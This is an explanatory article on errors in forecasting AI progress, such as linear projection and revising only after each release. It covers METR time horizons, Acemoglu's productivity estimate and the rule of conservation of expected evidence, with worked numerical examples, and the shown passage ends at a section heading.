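# Forecasting AI from what it can do today: linear projection and updating only after each release

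## What the two errors are

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the future and how widely people will use them. Forecasters work from test scores, spending figures, expert surveys and arguments about how the technology works. Developers release more capable systems every few months, so anyone who forecasts five years ahead has to make assumptions, stated or not, about systems that nobody has built yet.

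Critics accuse many forecasters of two connected errors. One is to base forecasts on present systems. The plainest form of this error is the present-capability assumption, which holds that future AI will be able to do only what current systems can do, though people may apply it more widely. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, summed up the imagined technology as "LLMs, but better". LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Linear projection is a milder form that allows for improvement but adds the same amount of progress in each future period as in the last one.

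The other error is to update only after each release. The forecaster keeps the same forecast until a new system comes out, finds the system better than expected, raises the forecast, and then projects from the new system as before. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this pattern after GPT-4's release in 2023 alarmed many people who had not previously worried about AI.

Projecting from present systems leads almost automatically to updating only after each release. If a forecaster assumes that the best system in 2030 will do only what the best system can do today, the forecast changes only when a new release does more. Between releases, the forecaster has no reason to revise, because the method leaves out evidence that might suggest improvement, such as a steady rise over earlier years or larger computers on order. After a release, the forecaster changes the forecast but keeps the same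 method, so the next release is also a surprise. Revising when a new system appears is reasonable, since new systems carry information. The error is waiting for a release to learn something that earlier evidence already supported.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

A forecast that AI "will get much better" is too vague to score, so forecasters tie their claims to measurements, most often benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many AI systems, usually reporting the percentage each system gets right.

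Any single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. They describe the usual pattern with an S-shaped curve, score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far below that point, the score stays near zero even as the system improves. Far above it, the score stays near 100%, and researchers call the benchmark saturated. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

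The time horizon is an attempt at a measure with no such ceiling. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software and machine learning. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, and takes a person three seconds. Another, at 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data between two formats after working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and a task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Each AI system then tried each task about eight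 times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each system. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. p reaches 80% when the whole expression inside σ is about 1.39, at the shorter length t = h × e^(−1.39/β). In the data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

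The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running measurements, reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each task at the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

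The estimates are also rough. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The rate of growth is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. The method is less reliable for newer systems. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of METR's November update.

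### Three ways of projecting

Suppose a quantity now stands at y, and over the last period it grew by an amount g, which multiplied it by a factor r. To forecast n periods ahead, a forecaster can assume no change, which gives y; equal steps, which give y + n × g; or a constant growth rate, which gives y × r^n. The second method is linear projection. The third is one kind of trend extrapolation, the general name for continuing a measured pattern. Business forecasters have long used the two simplest rules. O'Reilly's *Naive Models* describes taking this period's sales as the forecast for the next and, where there is a trend, adding the latest change.

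Suppose the time horizon of the best AI system is 1 hour today and doubles every six months, so it will be 16 hours in two years. Three forecasters, who know the past but not the future, each give a median forecast for that date, meaning the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Every six months they look at the newest system and forecast again for the same date. The change from one forecast to the next is the forecast revision.

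| When the forecast is made | Horizon at that time | No change | Equal steps | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 hour | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| After 6 months | 2 hours | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| After 12 months | 4 hours | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| After 18 months | 8 hours | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| After 24 months | 16 hours | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The no-change forecaster predicts the current value. The equal-steps forecaster sees that the horizon was half an hour six months ago, so the latest gain is half an hour, and four more gains of that size make 3 hours. Six months later the latest gain is a full hour and three periods remain, so the forecast is 2 + 3 = 5 hours. The next two forecasts are 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 hours and 8 + 4 = 12 hours. Both forecasters revise upward every time, the no-change forecaster by 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and the equal-steps forecaster by 2, 3, 4 and 4 hours.

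The equal-steps forecaster expects progress, measures it, and raises the estimate of its speed at every release, but never accounts for the step itself continuing to grow. The effect is starker when forecasting a date. Asked today when the horizon will reach 16 hours, this forecaster sees 15 hours still to gain at half an hour per half-year and answers fifteen years. Asked again every six months, the forecaster answers seven years, then three, then one. The no-change forecaster answers "never" until the horizon reaches 16 hours.

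Linear projection is an error only where progress is not linear, which has to be established by measurement. If the horizon had really gained half an hour every half-year, it would have gone from 1 hour to 3, and the equal-steps forecaster would have been right from the start. The constant-growth forecaster, recalculating the growth rate each time, would have predicted 16 hours, then about 5.1, 3.6 and 3.1. Growth rates do fall in practice. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter of Jacob Steinhardt's course notes, gives the example of Tesla, whose revenue grew by around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020. At that pace, it would account for more than half of the US economy by 2035.

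### Linear on which scale

The word "linear" is confusing here unless the scale is named. On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, while on a logarithmic scale they represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as long as the step from 8 hours to 16. The doubling horizon in the example curves steeply upward on an ordinary scale but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, so extending that straight line means predicting exponential growth.

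Writers on AI use "linear" in two senses. The blog post *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* blames a human bias toward assuming that linear trends will continue, and by "linear" it means growth by equal amounts in equal periods. METR's note uses "linear extrapolation" for the proposed remedy, which is to assume that the time horizon will keep doubling, roughly once every seven months on the original measurements. Below, linear projection always means growth by equal amounts in the units of the question, whether hours or percentage points.

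The same progress can also look linear on one measure and exponential on another. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which the best systems rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. They then fitted a formula that converts scores on this scale into time horizons. Under that formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year.

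*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens with a simple model in which a task is a chain of n steps, each of which fails independently with probability ε. The longest chain that a system completes with probability q, called its horizon, is n = log q / log(1 − ε), or roughly −log q / ε, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. With a 1% error rate per step, a system has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If the error rate is then halved three times, the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to about 138, 277 and 554, while the success rate on the original 69-step task rises from 50% to about 71%, 84% and 92%.

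The horizon rises by more each time, while the score rises by less. A forecaster who expected equal gains and had seen only the first improvement would predict a horizon of about 207 steps next, which is too low, and a score of about 92%, which is too high. So linear projection overestimates AI on a benchmark near its ceiling, and a fair test of forecasters has to allow for that.

Even the logarithmic scale is a choice, and equal multiples of task length need not be equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each multiplication of task length. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes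 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

### What AI can do and how far people use it

A forecast of capability predicts what a system can do when someone tries it on a task, while a forecast of use predicts how many people and firms will give it that task and what the effects will be. The present-capability assumption is only about capability. Someone who holds it may still predict great economic change as people put existing systems to work, and someone who expects rapid technical progress may predict that offices will adopt new systems slowly.

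The gap between capability and use is wide even for a measure as concrete as the time horizon. METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. METR's test tasks are self-contained and a newly hired contractor could follow the instructions, whereas an employee relies on months of background knowledge. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Some work is worth handing over only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the share of work that AI takes over, because the remaining failures may take more human labour to fix.

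Trends in use and capability can also diverge. Steinhardt's notes give a parallel from February 2020, when the number of COVID-19 cases was rising but the number of free intensive-care beds was still flat. Anyone extrapolating from the beds would have expected little to change. Similarly, a forecaster who extrapolates from sales of AI products, or from their effect on output, can miss a change already visible in test results. The opposite mistake is to treat a rising test result as a forecast of sales. A failed prediction about adoption is weak evidence that the forecaster misjudged the technology.

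### Telling an error from bad luck

The worked example makes two of its forecasters look foolish because it assumes that the doubling will continue, which real forecasters can't know. Someone who gave a low forecast in 2022 because they thought progress might well stall could have reasoned soundly and been unlucky. One low forecast therefore doesn't show that the forecaster reasoned badly, however large the miss. The size of a miss is also a poor guide for quantities that grow by multiples, because a horizon forecast of 16 hours can turn out 50 hours too low but never more than 16 hours too high.

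The direction of a forecaster's errors over many questions is more informative. If the forecaster's medians are sound, outcomes should land above them about half the time. The chance that ten independent outcomes all land above is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that eight or more do is about 1 in 18. With 40 questions, a smaller share is enough, since 30 or more would land above by luck only about once in 900 times. Such a result would be evidence of a faulty method, provided that someone fixed the list of questions before the answers came in. A collection of famous underestimates, picked afterwards because they look bad, doesn't show how common underestimates are.

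Independence is the hard condition to meet. One new training method can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same season, and a forecaster who didn't foresee it will then miss a dozen times for a single reason. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors in their time-horizon estimates were also highly correlated between systems, because an unusually easy or hard batch of tasks shifts every system's estimated horizon in the same direction. Ten missed forecasts about ten systems measured on those tasks may therefore count for little more than one. Questions about different abilities that resolve in different years are closer to independent.

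## Economic forecasts that assume AI stays as it is

Erdil's essay, published in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter in March 2025, collects several forecasts and descriptions of AI that later progress made out of date. Because he picked them afterwards, they can illustrate the error but not how common it is, and they illustrate it only if each text really makes the assumption he finds in it.

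Erdil compares two ways of forecasting. One extrapolates from past capabilities and their rate of change. The other estimates how hard a task should be to automate, using the abilities and resource needs of the human brain, the supply of training data and the resources needed to tell a system whether it has succeeded. He thinks extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but not for those it can't do at all or does very badly. He also expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks it can't yet do. If he is right, a forecaster who only extrapolates will miss most of those gains.

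Linear projection can mislead partly because benchmark scores stay near zero at first, leaving no trend to extend. When Erdil wrote, there were no good tests of remote office work or robotics, but he expected that a straight line through the results of the systems of the time on such tests might put success decades or even centuries away. Capabilities can also jump, as mathematics scores did when developers let language models compute for longer before answering.

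### The earlier examples

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk from computerisation. Erdil quotes their statement that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for each contingency. He treats the statement as a failed prediction because deep learning systems learn from examples.

Most of what Frey and Osborne write after the quoted statement suggests the opposite. They write that computerisation is spreading beyond rule-based work to every non-routine task for which enough data exists. They say programmers can "specify" a problem when it has a measurable standard of success, and they explain how data supplies such a standard. They expected algorithms to learn to write programs and eventually to improve on human programmers. They also tell a story about their predecessors that is much like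 Erdil's. In 2004, Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for a left turn against oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

Frey and Osborne did use present capability in another part of their method. Together with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not by asking whether "state of the art" equipment could do all the tasks, given enough data. They then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations, based on nine measures of skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. Frey and Osborne judged that highly creative work was unlikely to be automated in the next few decades, because nobody could state human creative values clearly enough to encode them. Image generators later avoided that obstacle by learning from examples,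 which supports Erdil's criticism. But the forecast was about whole occupations, and producing pictures is only part of a designer's job.

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb described AI in their book *Prediction Machines* as an advance in statistics that would make prediction cheap. Erdil thinks this view generalises from the systems of 2012 to 2019, which mostly learned from labelled examples to assign labels to new cases, and that generative AI overturned it. In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024), the economists maintained that tools that write and draw are still prediction engines. This is a defensible description of the mechanism, since a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. But a definition of prediction wide enough to include writing an essay does little to help a forecaster work out which tasks AI will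 do next. Still, in one of the sentences Erdil quotes from the book, the economists expected cheap prediction to emerge "in surprising new places".

Ng's article, written for business executives, contains much less of a forecast than Erdil's use of it suggests. *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016) explained that almost all recent progress came from systems that turn an input into a simple response, such as speech into a transcript. Erdil reproduces a table from the article and points out that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, all prominent abilities by 2025. Ng, who then led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, mainly predicted that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, now or in the near future. He didn't say in that prediction what would happen to longer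 tasks. He allowed that a breakthrough might well bring higher levels of intelligence, although he saw no clear path to one. A few months later, Stanford's *Andrew Ng* (2017) reported his view that existing uses were a small fraction of what would soon be possible. The table described AI in 2016, so it isn't a failed forecast, but it does show that a list of abilities from that year would have been little help in guessing those of 2025.

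Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI, used linear projection in a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*. He guessed that AI had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, at least in the research on probability that he knew best, and he put the same question to specialists in other subfields. At a steady pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He concluded that at least a century probably remained "at current rates of progress".

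To check whether the pace was steady, Hanson asked people if they had noticed any acceleration. In 2012 they had not, but later answers differed. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists four answers from 2014 to 2016 that reported acceleration and two that reported slowing. Three of these four, given in 2015 and 2016, placed the acceleration within the previous two to five years. A forecaster who took those answers seriously had a reason to abandon linear projection well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Yet in 2019 Hanson still thought AI was probably at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

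The sample was also small and informal. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, discusses why these answers conflict with surveys that put human-level AI thirty or forty years away. One possible reason it gives is that Hanson asked people in conversation, which may have led them to agree with him, since their answers matched his own. A larger survey that used the same method later implied about 36 years to human-level AI, compared with 372 for Hanson's respondents.

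### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The most influential recent forecast that Erdil criticises is in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu estimated how far AI would raise total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

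In round numbers, Acemoglu's calculation starts with a study by Eloundou and colleagues, which implies that large language models could automate or speed up tasks worth about 20% of US wages, which economists call "exposed" tasks. Svanberg and colleagues had found that automation would pay for itself in only 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision, and Acemoglu applied that fraction to all exposed tasks. This leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks. AI saves about 30% of labour costs on those tasks, and labour makes up about half of total costs, so the total saving is 0.30 × 0.5 = 15%. The gain over ten years is 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7%.

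Erdil gets 0.8% from the same inputs because he multiplies by the implied productivity gain (1/0.85 − 1 = 17.6%), whereas Hulten's theorem uses the cost saving. Acemoglu's first draft put the overall gain at no more than 0.71%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He argued that even this was probably too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while some later gains would have to come from tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success.

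Three of the inputs depend on how good and how cheap AI is, and Acemoglu holds all three at early values. The exposed share reflects language models of about 2023. The 23% reflects what computer vision cost at the time of the study, and it should rise as AI gets cheaper. The labour saving comes from experiments with the tools then available. The remaining input, labour's share of costs, describes the economy rather than the technology. The table below applies the same formula to different inputs. Its first row uses Acemoglu's rounded figures, and the others are illustrations, not forecasts.

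| Case | Exposed tasks | Share worth automating | Cost saving | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs, rounded | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Twice as many exposed tasks | 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| All tasks exposed | 100% | 23% | 15% | 3.5% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 20% | 100% | 15% | 3.0% |
| All three inputs doubled | 40% | 46% | 30% | 5.5% |

Increasing the exposed share alone matters less than Erdil's criticism might suggest. Even if AI could help with every task in the economy, the gain would be only 3.5% if the other inputs stayed the same. The estimate grows quickly only when several inputs rise together, which is likely if AI becomes both better and cheaper. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so larger estimates are less reliable.

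*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to models that keep improving. In a randomised experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, some without AI and the rest with one of thirteen language models. Each extra year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Merali projected a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks (19.9%) by the gain on each (175.1%) and the labour share (57%).

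Much of the gap between Acemoglu's 0.7% and Merali's 20% comes from the choice of filter and formula rather than from better models. Merali left out the 23% filter, assuming that AI stays cheap to run, and restoring it lowers the result to 4.6%. Merali also used a 175.1% rise in productivity where Hulten's theorem requires a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour saves about 64% of the time on each unit. With that saving, the formula gives about 7% without the filter and 1.7% with it, so the projected improvement in models more than doubles Acemoglu's estimate. Merali keeps the exposed share at its original value, so the projection leaves out tasks that AI only later learns to do.

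Other economists have reached much higher figures than Acemoglu from similar measures of present capability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Acemoglu's estimate comes to about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. Aghion and Bunel, who started from the tasks that GPT-4 could do with supporting software, got 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on adoption and on how many tasks are profitable to automate. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of the AI company Anthropic. It finds nearly the same exposed share and labour share in both, and traces the whole gap between their results to the time saved on each task.

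Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework and counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. It projects productivity gains of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. What generative AI can do now may be a tolerable guide to the next ten years, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for fifty.

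### Acemoglu's defence

Acemoglu (2024) limits his forecast to ten years because he thinks nobody can predict with any confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years, but that most economic effects within a decade "must involve existing technologies and improvements to them". The argument has some force, because firms need time to test a new system, buy it and rearrange work around it, and a system that arrives in the eighth year has little time to affect the economy by the tenth. But Acemoglu acknowledges that AI will improve during the decade, and his calculation doesn't include that improvement.

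Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate in two years of new models, so whatever else is wrong with the forecast, he has not raised it after each release. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports it as a productivity gain of roughly 0.55% over a decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated and a rise of 1% or 1.5% in GDP. Erdil had described the productivity figure as growth in economic output, but Acemoglu's estimate for output is larger.

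Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He doubts that it is near, because current models perform badly on many aspects of real work and fail where human judgement is most valuable. This is his clearest disagreement with Erdil. He bases a claim about the next decade on the weaknesses of current models, which support the claim only if they last.

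*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects instead that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but sets aside the most important ways they could arise. Automated research is an obvious candidate. Aghion and Bunel expect the gains from AI to be temporary unless it also automates the production of ideas, in which case each advance could help bring about the next.

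### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed at which people, organisations and institutions can change limits AI's economic effects, even when the underlying methods improve quickly.

Gans and Goldfarb, two of the economists who wrote *Prediction Machines*, hold similar views. IESE Business School (2023) reported Gans's view that transforming whole systems with AI takes time and new ways of thinking. Goldfarb told the Rotman School of Management that most companies were just trying to do what they had always done a little better, and that AI had so far been an expense if anything. Companies have to pay for data and training first, so they need a very large payoff to justify the investment, and they are still working out what that payoff would be.

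Merali's experiment contains a small example of people limiting what they get from AI. Models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, but when professionals used them, the quality of the finished work stayed about the same from one generation to the next. Merali attributes this to people stopping once the work is good enough. AI also raised pay by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 a minute on tasks that involved several steps in other software. Participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, so this gap may partly reflect the setup.

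How strongly this supports slow adoption depends on the kind of AI. A person who uses a chatbot has to learn what it is good for and check its work. A system that could take over a whole job would require less learning and checking, and a new company could build itself around such systems without retraining anyone. The argument for slow adoption is therefore weaker if it assumes that AI will remain an assistant, which is one way of assuming that AI stays as it is. Laws, liability and customers' distrust could still delay the adoption of a system that needs no human partner.

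The employment data reviewed by Karger and colleagues are mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 13% relative fall in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar falls in Denmark, but no link to whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI, which suggests the falls may have had another cause. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable. Davis found that employment in exposed sectors had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen.

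None of this helps decide between Acemoglu's view and Erdil's. An extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, so national statistics could look the same whether Acemoglu's estimate is right or AI has had no effect. Gains as large as Aghion and Bunel expect should become visible within several years. If they don't, that would be evidence against the larger economic forecasts, but much weaker evidence against high estimates of what AI can do.

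### Reasoning from the brain

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil proposes to start from the fact that human brains can do them. He lists resources that should be enough to build a neural network with the same ability:

- computing speed of about 10^15 operations per second, a rough estimate for the brain;
- about 10^24 operations for training, because a person lives for roughly 10^9 seconds by the age of 30;
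- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit taken from the size of the genome, which an evolutionary search could find with far fewer than 10^45 operations;
- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

Erdil thinks developers already have everything on this list for most tasks except the algorithm. To estimate when they might find it, he assumes that doing so will take more computing than has been used so far, which is probably 10^26 to 10^30 operations, but no more than 10^45. He treats every tenfold step in that range as equally likely to bring success. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is three steps. From 10^30 there are 15 steps to the top, so the chance of success is 3/15, or 20%. From 10^26 there are 19 steps, and the chance is about 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of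 human-level AI by 2030. He then argues the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The same reasoning suggests which tasks AI will master first. Evolution had much longer to refine perception and movement than scientific reasoning, so human brains probably have no especially efficient algorithm for science. Eloundou and colleagues treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist automation by language models, but Erdil expected such tasks to be relatively open to automation by AI in general.

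The weakest step is the assumption that every tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, which no measurement supports. If the upper limit were 10^40, the 20% would become 30%. Erdil also counts all the computing used so far as a search for better algorithms, although much of it trains systems whose design is already known. A summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide, objects more broadly that hardware trends won't predict human-level AI because software appears to be a substantial bottleneck. Erdil answers by expressing the software problem as an amount of computing, which works only if more computing finds better software.

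The method also relies on extrapolation, since the expected thousandfold increase in computing is a forecast that continues recent growth. The result is the probability of one event, so it can't be compared directly with Acemoglu's 0.7%. Turning it into a productivity forecast would require further assumptions about adoption and about AI that falls short of human level.

Earlier forecasts of human-level AI also give reason for caution. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil used a similar argument, combining an estimate of the brain's computing power with the growth of computer hardware, to predict human-level AI in 2029, a date that has not yet arrived. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier failed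 predictions. Predictions most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. The collection mixes many methods, so it doesn't show that reasoning from the brain does worse than extrapolation.

### What economists expect if progress is fast

Acemoglu's paper is one economist's calculation. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and asked separately how capable AI would be in 2030 and what the economy would look like at each level of capability.

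Respondents chose among three scenarios. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay its use.

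In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a 47% probability to moderate AI progress and 14% to rapid progress, for a total of 61%. So most of these economists did not assume that AI would stay as it is. Their 14% falls within the 10–20% range that Erdil calculated for human-level AI by the same year, though the two definitions differ and Erdil thought his own figure was too low.

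The median economist still forecast modest GDP growth of 2.5% a year, as did the median member of every other group, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts by governments and private firms. Economists who expected no sharp break cited past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. When asked to assume rapid AI progress, economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year and expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Respondents across all the expert groups attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

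Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement among experts came more from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different views about the pace of AI progress. This counts against Erdil's explanation of low forecasts, at least for this group. It doesn't rule the explanation out, because a respondent can accept a scenario as a premise and still picture something like a present-day chatbot when estimating its effects.

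Growth of 3.5% is far below what some theoretical models produce for comparable technology. In Korinek's model of an economy with AGI, productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 about a 50% chance if AI can broadly replace human labour, though they acknowledge that regulation and physical limits could prevent it. The economists in the survey were also less sure when they had to assume rapid progress. Their forecasts spread out, whereas they had clustered fairly closely when the economists could weigh the scenarios themselves.

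## What probability theory says about revising a forecast after each release

Unlike Acemoglu, some forecasters raise their estimates after every release, and critics complain that they could have predicted these revisions and made them sooner. Probability theory supports part of this complaint, since some patterns of revision are inconsistent, but others that look just as suspicious are sound.

### The average revision must be zero

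The relevant rule is conservation of expected evidence: today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold after seeing new evidence. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, who set out the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Let H be a claim about the future and E a possible observation, such as the next AI model passing a certain test. H can come true together with E or without it, and these cases don't overlap, so

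P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H | E) means the probability of H once E has happened. By definition, P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E), and the same holds for not-E. Therefore

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two probabilities the forecaster might hold after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. Since this average equals the present probability, the average change is zero. The same reasoning applies to tests with many possible results and to the mean forecast of a quantity.

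If one result would raise the probability of a hypothesis, the opposite result must lower it. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which accusers treated both fear and calm in a prisoner as proof of guilt. A forecaster who would take a strong new model as a sign that human-level AI is near must take a weak one as a sign that it is further off.

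The rule constrains only the average revision, but people often misread it as meaning that nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models change their stated beliefs, describes the rule informally in this mistaken way, although the equation it uses is correct. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) repeats the informal version.

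Carlsmith gives a counterexample in which someone is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. Their probability will almost certainly rise, because there is a 99% chance that it will go to 100%. But that rise would be only one point, and there is a 1% chance of a 99-point fall. The expected change is zero, so they can't move to 100% before reading the newspaper.

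Carlsmith's main concern is existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and permanently ruin humanity's future. Suppose a person thinks it 80% likely that a coming model will be alarmingly capable. If it is, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

They can be 80% confident that they will become more worried when the model appears. Their estimate would rise by 8 points in that case and fall by 32 otherwise, so the average change is still zero.

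The inconsistent version of this person is also 80% sure that the model will be very capable, but says today that the risk would then be only 20%. That gives an overall risk of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. When the model arrives, they jump to 50%. Carlsmith shows how this could cost money. Before the release, the person agrees that if the model turns out to be very capable, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe happens. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them then. Once the model is out, they value it at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

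Carlsmith found the same fault in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. If catastrophe requires such AI, the two figures imply a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, once the AI exists. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened than that when facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. If he had expected to put the risk at 30% at that point, for instance, his 2021 estimate should have been at least 0.65 × 30%, or about 20%. Both numbers were already in his report, so he could notice the problem without waiting for a new system.

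### How far a probability can rise

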